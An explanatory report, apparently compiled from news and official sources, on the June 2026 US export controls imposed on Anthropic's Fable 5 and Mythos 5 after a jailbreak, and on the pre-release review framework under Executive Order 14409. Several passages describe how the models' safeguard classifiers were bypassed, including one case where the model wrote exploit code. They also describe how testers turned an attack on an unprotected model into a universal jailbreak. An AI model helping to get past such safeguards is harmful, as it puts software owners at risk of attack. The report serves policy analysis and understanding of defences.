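# Government review of frontier AI models after a jailbreak: the 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and pre-release testing in the United States

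## Background: the models, the agencies and the meaning of a jailbreak

On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models that the American company Anthropic had released three days earlier. Officials acted after learning that researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's protections against misuse. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and has since reviewed leading models before release under a framework it calls voluntary. The law firm HSF Kramer describes the June order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time.

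The worry behind the order was hacking. It goes back two months further, to a different Anthropic model.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected defenders through a programme named Project Glasswing, not to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source code before attackers had a comparable model, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits to pay for the work. US policy now uses the term "trusted partner" for an organisation that has access to a model before the public or instead of the public.

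Two skills are relevant to why the company held the model back. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software, and exploit development means writing code that takes advantage of it, for instance to crash a machine or take control of it. An attacker needs both. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found. Opus 4.6 had turned those flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Company engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for ways to run code on a remote machine, and had a complete exploit by morning.

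Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this. Carlini and colleagues attributed the skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so a developer trying to build a model that programs better can end up with a capable hacking tool. A few weeks later, in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) named exploit development as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

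Those figures come from the company that makes the model, so outside checks matter. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published one in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute ran the model against a simulated corporate network. A full takeover required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether it could break into a well-defended system.

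The research group Epoch AI then reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Its index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, puts Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend (the 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months). The evidence on vulnerability discovery is less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Glasswing was spending heavily on the search, and older models might have found many of the same bugs on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, received one low-severity flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. There is good evidence that the model was a jump forward in building exploits, but less that it was one in finding flaws. This matters for the June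 jailbreak because most of what it produced was a list of flaws.

Officials reacted to Mythos Preview before any of this outside evidence existed. On 7 April, the day of the Glasswing announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's leaders to the Treasury to warn them about the model. *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported the meeting from unnamed sources. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed it on television, according to *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (Claims Journal, 2026). A letter to Bessent dated 3 June, published on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website, expressed fear that models like Mythos could "supercharge" attackers and criticised the Treasury for cutting back bank supervision at the same time.

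In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within six to twelve months and could release them without protections against misuse. By 2 June, the project's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the programme.

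### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out together on 9 June and use the same underlying model. Anthropic explained at the launch that Fable 5 went to the general public with strong protections, while Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity protections lifted. Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks and costs less than half as much to use.

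The model names are easy to confuse. The law firm HSF Kramer, for example, wrote in its note on the affair that Anthropic released Mythos 5 in April, but the April model was Mythos Preview.

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop" safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. Seven days later it judged its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". The launch announcement mentions a few months of improvement but does not explain the change within that week.

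### Safeguards, classifiers and jailbreaks

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, limit who gets access, and monitor use for suspicious patterns. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests. No single safeguard is reliable, so the company depends on the combination.

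The most important layer here is the classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. If a Fable 5 user asks for help breaking into a server, the classifier flags the request as dangerous and stops Fable 5 from responding. The request then goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user gets a notice of the switch. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training a rival model on its answers.

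A classifier can't tell from the words "Find the weak points in this code" whether the request is a routine one from the person who maintains the code or a worrying one from a thief. Anthropic dealt with this by blocking a good deal of probably harmless work along with the harmful.

A jailbreak, which some sources call a bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It gives the user access to abilities the model already has. It therefore mattered to officials that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared the same underlying model. If Fable 5's cyber safeguards failed completely, any subscriber would have roughly the capabilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders.

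Most jailbreaks are only partial. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour. For example, the model might point out flaws in a program but still refuse every request to attack it. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide enough range of harmful behaviours for someone to work through an entire attack with the model's help. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a milder category for jailbreaks that only unlock requests the classifier was blocking out of caution. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and expects people to keep finding minor and narrow ones.

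The danger of a jailbreak depends largely on its breadth and its capability gain, which is how far the jailbroken model takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Even a broad jailbreak could be almost useless to an attacker if weaker public models do the same work without one. A narrow jailbreak could still be serious if the one thing it unlocks is available nowhere else. The comparison has to include open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot withdraw downloaded copies or monitor how people use them.

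### The bodies that test models

Pre-release evaluation is the testing of a model and its safeguards, before general release, by someone other than its developer. In the US government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is mainly responsible for this testing. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, and began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute.

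CAISI has access to models because developers agree to provide it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these covered access to major new models before and after public release, joint research, and feedback on possible safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the agreements as not legally binding. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, a month after Mythos Preview, and CAISI renegotiated its older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards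 reduced or removed, because testers learn little about what a model can do if it only refuses their requests.

How much testers find depends heavily on what the company shares. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave the American and British institutes several versions of its models, from completely unprotected to fully protected, along with design documents and direct access to the classifiers' scores. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it step by step to the protected ones, which would have been much harder for an outsider with an ordinary account. They built a universal jailbreak this way, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards because patching that one jailbreak would have left the underlying weakness in place.

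CAISI's agreements provide for access and comment but give it no veto, and NIST's announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements". *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the news outlet Transformer, credits the centre with the right expertise but finds it short of money, authority and influence. It also reports that CAISI had only a peripheral part in the decision to impose the June controls. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute tests American models with the companies' permission and cannot hold back a release in the United States.

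Executive Order 14409, which Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave two security bodies a larger role. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, leads work on a classified benchmark for cyber capability. The National Cyber Director, whose White House office coordinates cybersecurity policy, also takes part. The benchmark is for deciding which systems are covered frontier models, the ones that the government designates for pre-release review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the review as voluntary and as stopping short of licensing or compulsory clearance, so the order gives neither body the power to stop a release.

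### The Bureau of Industry and Security

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls on dual-use goods and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives it the authority to compel compliance, and it applies that law through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Only BIS determines whether the regulations cover an item or activity and which licensing requirements apply.

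The Code of Federal Regulations (*15 C.F.R. § 734.13*) defines an export first as a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner. A licence is permission from BIS to make an export that the rules would otherwise forbid. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the regulations treat as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. According to BIS's *Deemed exports*, the rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents. It therefore covers a foreign engineer in California on a temporary work visa, but not one with a green card.

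BIS normally sets licence requirements in published rules that apply to everyone, but it can also impose them on a single company, without a public rule, by sending an is-informed letter. The letter takes effect immediately and tells the company that it needs a licence for the exports named. HSF Kramer cites letters that the chipmaker Nvidia received in 2025 about sales to China, and sees BIS using such letters increasingly often.

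BIS's *Penalties* gives a criminal maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation of the export regulations. The administrative fine can reach $374,474 per violation (the January 2025 figure, which rises with inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars it from any transaction under the regulations and makes it unlawful for others to join it in one. To prevent an imminent violation, BIS can issue a renewable temporary denial order for up to 180 days without first hearing from the company. A developer that sells one online service worldwide would probably fear losing its export privileges more than the fines.

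## The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic let the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations try to break Fable 5's safeguards alongside its own staff in the weeks before the model launched on Tuesday 9 June. None of them had found a universal jailbreak by then. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the total testing time at thousands of hours.

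The first public claim of a jailbreak came soon after the launch, from the pseudonymous hacker Pliny the Liberator, who is known for breaking AI models' protections. Pliny posted screenshots of answers on subjects such as cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic disputed the claim, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports. The company said Pliny had only got past the model's conversational refusals, which are separate from the classifiers that guard against the most dangerous requests. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained information that was already public.

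Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a Glasswing partner, made the finding that led to the order. While testing Fable 5 that week, its researchers found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards so that it pointed out software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the news then reached the government more or less by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. This account comes from two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon. The company has said only that governments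 often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps the details private.

According to an Anthropic source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called the company at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a "national security threat" but did not explain it. The models were still running when the deadline passed. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

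Bloomberg News saw a copy of the letter, and the News Times reprinted its story as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In the letter, Lutnick required Anthropic, until further notice, to get an individual licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and explained how to apply. Reuters also saw the letter. Its story, reprinted in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reports that Lutnick also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

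Reuters and Bloomberg disagree about whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions. Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for them, though he cited laws about that kind of use. He probably named the type of danger but did not say what made it urgent that Friday, which would fit Anthropic's complaint that the letter lacked specific details of the security concern.

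### Why an order about foreign nationals ended access for everyone

The letter did not bar Americans from using either model, but Anthropic cut them off too because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. The deemed-export rule also covers many foreign nationals inside the United States, so knowing which country a customer was in would not have been enough. The letter took effect immediately, which left the company no time to build a check, and every mistake could have been a violation.

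The order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes in its summary of the letter. Even a service limited to verified Americans would therefore have had to run without some of the people who normally work on it.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted the models gone for everyone, and that they used export controls knowing Anthropic could only comply by withdrawing the models altogether. There is decent evidence for this. According to the Anthropic source, the demand at 1 p.m. was to take both models down, with no distinction between foreign and American users. An official also told Axios that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had hardened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Officials seem to have asked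 for a full withdrawal first, then used the export order to force it when the request failed.

### Rival accounts of the order

Administration officials blamed Anthropic's attitude. One cited its "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and a source familiar with the calls said the company had brushed off the government's first concerns. Another official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

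David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump and used to be his AI and crypto czar, made the most specific accusation. He wrote on X on 13 June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as no serious risk and refused to fix it. Sacks said the administration had then reluctantly imposed the controls. Senior White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to work with them. Fortune (2026) repeats Politico's report that Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

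People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. They say the company was told in the first call to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes and was given no details. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was available. An official told Fox Business that the company had said he was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached, while a source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

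Much of this depends on what officials asked Anthropic to do. Herrera and Nolan describe a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. If officials asked the company to remove them by mid-afternoon, it clearly declined, and neither side really disputes that. Refusing to repair the safeguards would be a more serious charge, but the evidence for it is the word of Sacks and unnamed officials, and unnamed people at or near the company deny it. Anthropic's eventual repair was a retrained classifier, announced 18 days later, so removing the models was probably the only thing it could have done within the 90-minute deadline.

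Anthropic's own account also needs careful reading. The company said on 12 June that the government had given it "only verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It already knew about the jailbreak, because Amazon had told it about the finding, and in the same statement it mentioned a report that it had reviewed and believed was the basis of the order. It lacked the government's reasons for treating the jailbreak as an emergency. The statement also describes the results as a few minor flaws that were already known, and omits the exploit code that Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June. The company's defence was that other public models could do the same work, a claim that needs testing.

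Some officials' descriptions of the jailbreak went much further. In the version Fox Business published, Amazon and five unnamed companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. That would be close to a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic says nobody had found.

The parties also disagree about whether the government had cleared Fable 5 for release. Anthropic says it received explicit approval. Officials say the company failed to "honor" Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week before the launch. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had presented the release to Anthropic as the first test of that order. Neither side has produced a document to support its account. The order set up a voluntary process with no formal clearance, so Anthropic may have mistaken an official's informal assent for formal approval.

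### Suspicions about China

*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a different explanation for the order. It cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, write that some weeks before the order, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that were to receive Mythos. The administration approved the list. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more organisations, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The *Post* reported that this damaged trust, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Other reports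 identified the South Korean company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

According to the White House, the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this episode. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off the telecommunications firm when the government asked, without being threatened. An Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House did not bring up Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls. The episode began before 9 June, so the model must have been Mythos Preview.

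The suspicions about China help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which the jailbreak alone does not explain well. Glasswing partners already had that model with its cyber protections lifted, so they did not need a jailbreak. Lutnick's reference to foreign military intelligence also fits a worry about where the models might end up. It seems likely that officials already distrusted Anthropic's control over access and that Amazon's report then prompted them to act. But the evidence for this comes mostly from anonymous sources, and the government has not confirmed it.

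Some people suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk". Sacks said that dispute played no part in the June decision, and a White House official told Axios the same. Transformer wrote that it was hard to tell from outside whether this was true.

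### The phone call and the official explanation

The government gave no official explanation for the order in the first week, Duncan (2026) reported in *The Washington Post* on 18 June. That day, a bipartisan group of House members wrote to the Commerce Department to ask for one. In the letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published, they had to rely on "publicly available accounts" and conversations with experts to describe the order.

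Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a fuller answer on 14 July, when he appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. His prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), was about the bureau's funding, but Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him about the report that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of how risky it was to let the model spread.

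Jassy's call may have brought the problem to officials' attention, and they may then have made their own assessment. If so, they had only about a day to make it, between his conversation with Bessent and the 90-minute ultimatum. The National Security Agency's earlier lobbying makes it more believable that someone in government had already thought about the wider risk.

It is less clear who did the evaluation. When Jayapal pressed Kessler on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged elsewhere in the Commerce Department and named CAISI. But CAISI reportedly had only a peripheral part in the decision. Kessler also said the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but an is-informed letter does not require their formal sign-off.

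The public record contains many details about who called whom, but no government assessment from before 12 June showing what officials believed malicious users could do with Fable 5. Without one, nobody outside the government can check Kessler's answer.

### Two weeks of talks

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. On Monday they met officials at the Commerce Department, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined them. Axios named three people the company was sending, including Nicholas Carlini, who had led the published assessment of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. Meanwhile, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

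By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic had said at the launch were probably impossible. Many outside experts agree. On Thursday 18 June, Politico reported a more achievable plan, in which the government and Anthropic would restore access and jointly develop a way to judge when a future jailbreak was dangerous enough to matter.

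The first concession, on Friday 26 June, covered only Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for some trusted partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that these partners were more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to the letter, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

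Fable 5 stayed under the original order, so Mythos 5, which lacked Fable 5's cyber protections, came back first. This sequence makes more sense if officials cared most about knowing who the users were than if the jailbreak was their only concern. They could name every organisation with Mythos 5, whereas anyone with a subscription could use Fable 5.

To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often, so some routine coding and debugging now goes to the older Opus 4.8.

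Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's paraphrase of the government researchers' opinion. If it is accurate, CAISI thought well of the safeguards whose failure had led to the order, which makes it harder to tell what changed the Commerce Department's mind.

### The end of the controls

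Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on the evening of Tuesday 30 June. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cites an evaluation by BIS of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export control, diversion means goods reaching someone who should not have them. The word "now" implies that the risk had fallen since 12 June, but Lutnick did not say which change had reduced it. Neither Fox Business nor Axios, in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), could establish this. Lutnick also wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" is an odd verb here because the government calls its review of new models voluntary.

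Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Wednesday 1 July through Anthropic's own products, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services to follow. Mythos 5 was not quite back to where it had been before the order, although Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described a return to that situation. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners at home and abroad. Anthropic no longer needed a licence for any of them, but the foreign partners were apparently waiting for the company and officials to reach an understanding.

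### Anthropic's commitments of 30 June

Anthropic announced four commitments to the government along with the relaunch. It had already worked with federal testers for nearly two years, and it described the commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals.

- **Early access.** When a model "materially" advances capabilities that affect national security, designated government partners will get expanded access before the broad release. They can test both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic's technical staff working beside them.
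- **Information about jailbreaks and misuse.** Anthropic will investigate significant cases quickly, notify the appropriate officials, and hand over its new safeguards for independent testing. It will also share its threat intelligence reports before publication and take part in the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that Executive Order 14409 provides for.
- **Research.** The company will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and supply computing power for government testing.
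- **A common standard.** Anthropic will help the government and other developers write a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation, and will contribute tests and tools that officials can use on any company's models.

The announcement does not specify a minimum period of early access, an amount of computing power, or who decides whether a new model is enough of an advance to count.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June contains a shorter list of commitments. According to the summary in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report any malicious activity. The reporting commitment seems broader than the company's own promise, which covers only "significant" jailbreaks and misuse patterns.

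The letter's most important condition, quoted by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman in Reuters, is that the department may bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". CAISI's earlier testing agreements were not legally binding and carried no comparable threat. Anthropic can still decline to cooperate with a government test, but Lutnick might now respond by cutting off its foreign customers again.

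## Pre-release review under Executive Order 14409

When Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, the government was still working out a general procedure for reviewing new models. The procedure is based on section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the action against Anthropic.

### What section 3 provides

The Federal Register published the full order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department.

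The benchmark measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials set a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a covered frontier model. Only cyber ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was bad at breaking into computers would not qualify under this text.

Under the order, the NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, but the phrase could refer to the threshold or to the decision on a particular model. The law firm Ropes & Gray and the lobbying firm BGR both take it to mean that the director makes the final decision. The director does not have to consult the Commerce Department at this stage, so CAISI is not guaranteed a say in which models qualify.

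Because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will meet them, and the public cannot comment on them, as it usually can on a federal standard. Ropes & Gray also expects trouble for foreign developers, whose governments may not like them giving a model to an American intelligence agency. The order reduces the uncertainty somewhat by letting developers ask the government whether a model they are still building would be covered, and officials can share their assessments "as appropriate".

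Under the order, a developer with a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Many reports describe this as 30 days before public release, which normally comes later. Fortune (2026), for example, uses the phrase "before broader release".

If a developer wants to give a model to some banks and hospitals on 1 October so that they can repair their systems, the government's access could start on 1 September. The public might get the model on 2 October or in December. The order sets no length for the partner stage and no minimum for the government's stage, so the total delay before public release could be much longer or much shorter than 30 days. If a developer plans no partner stage, there is no obvious date to count back from, and the 30 days would presumably end at the public launch.

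The government's access is subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and "insider-risk" (the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks the model). The order leaves the details of these protections to the framework. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. The service also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models.

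The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but early access also gives the partners a commercial advantage. A bank, for example, could search its code with the best model a month before its competitors could. Ropes & Gray foresees a tiered market in which some companies regularly get the best models first.

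The final clause of section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the June export controls a "stark contradiction" of this clause. The controls are at odds with its spirit, but its legal effect is narrow. It stops officials from using section 3 as a source of licensing power. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, and Commerce relied on export-control law when it acted against Anthropic. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue the government for breaking the promise of a voluntary process.

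### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but rejected it a few hours before the signing, reportedly because David Sacks had raised concerns. BGR compared the two texts and found two notable differences, both in section 3. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, which some people in the industry had wanted to cut to 14, and the signed order allows 30.

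The other difference is in the list of officials to consult. The draft named the director of NIST, while the signed order names the Secretary of Commerce, acting through that director. Within a month of 2 June, Secretary Lutnick was personally involved in deciding when both Anthropic and OpenAI could release their models, which made the change look more significant than it would have at first.

Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the revision "a minor win for the tech industry". He thought Sacks had only delayed the order, since Trump then signed practically the same document. He seems right about the structure, which did not change, but testers lost two thirds of their maximum time, which is not a minor change for them.

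### The framework completed in August

The framework was due on 1 August. Early that month, an administration official confirmed that it was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with selected companies. The White House did not publish it, so outsiders know its contents mainly from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them afterwards.

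These people told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*) that a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If the account is accurate, this definition is wider than the order's because national security risks could include biological or chemical weapons as well as hacking. It is also narrower because it leaves out open models, for which the order makes no exception.

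Officials left open models out of the review, and the framework reportedly does not restrict them after release. Restrictions at that point would achieve little because downloaded copies cannot be recalled, but that is also a reason to test an open model beforehand, when its developer can still hold it back. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that the exclusion also covers the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Chinese developers would be unlikely to submit their models to the NSA anyway, so the exclusion makes the most difference for American open-weight developers. Some of them are unhappy about the exemption because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

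Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. Results from testing a near-final version apply to the product people will use, including its safeguards. But if the tests reveal a serious problem, the developer has already planned its launch and has little time to fix it.

The reported security rules require high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model. Axios also reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan reads this as a limit on the developer's own staff, which would be a big concession because AI companies use their unreleased models internally, for instance to write code, and could lose that use for a month. The reported wording does not settle whose employees it means, but the limit seems more likely to apply to government employees. The order's protections against insiders are conditions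 on the government's access, and a company would demand storage rules and access logs before lending out its most valuable property.

No single office runs the review under the framework. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, names Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick as joint leaders. It also says participants were still discussing on 4 August whether they needed another meeting, so the text may not have been quite as final as the White House said.

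### Who has seen it

Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft attended the August meetings. 高 reports that more than ten companies attended, while Nolan cites a source who saw only a handful when officials discussed the framework. Officials may have held more than one session, which would explain the difference.

Companies without an invitation did not learn the terms, nor did researchers, most of Congress or, apparently, allied governments. For its article *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, Axios asked the European Union and the United Kingdom whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners. The EU declined to comment and the UK did not reply. Five Democratic senators had written to the White House shortly before the meetings to ask what standards it used to evaluate models.

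In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable AI rules, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers and leaves everyone else uninformed, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A small company that hopes to build a frontier model next year would find it useful to know how long a review takes and what security it has to provide.

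Secrecy about the benchmark is easy to defend. The order makes it classified, and publishing it could show attackers which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous or help a developer tune a model to score just under the threshold. These arguments are much weaker for the review procedure. The order does not require secrecy about who conducts a review, how a company can object to a decision or how officials choose partners. The White House decided to keep those details private too, and it declined to comment when Axios asked about the decision.

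The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News released *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) came out. *The Many Open Questions* discusses what the framework leaves unclear, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. No amendment has been announced, but officials could amend an unpublished document without anyone outside the process noticing.

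Changes may come from a White House task force on "super intelligence", which has 120 days to make recommendations. Its co-chair, Scott Kupor, told Curi (2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*) that the group might divide AI regulation among several federal agencies. He also warned against basing fixed rules on "a static set of knowledge".

### GPT-5.6 as the first case

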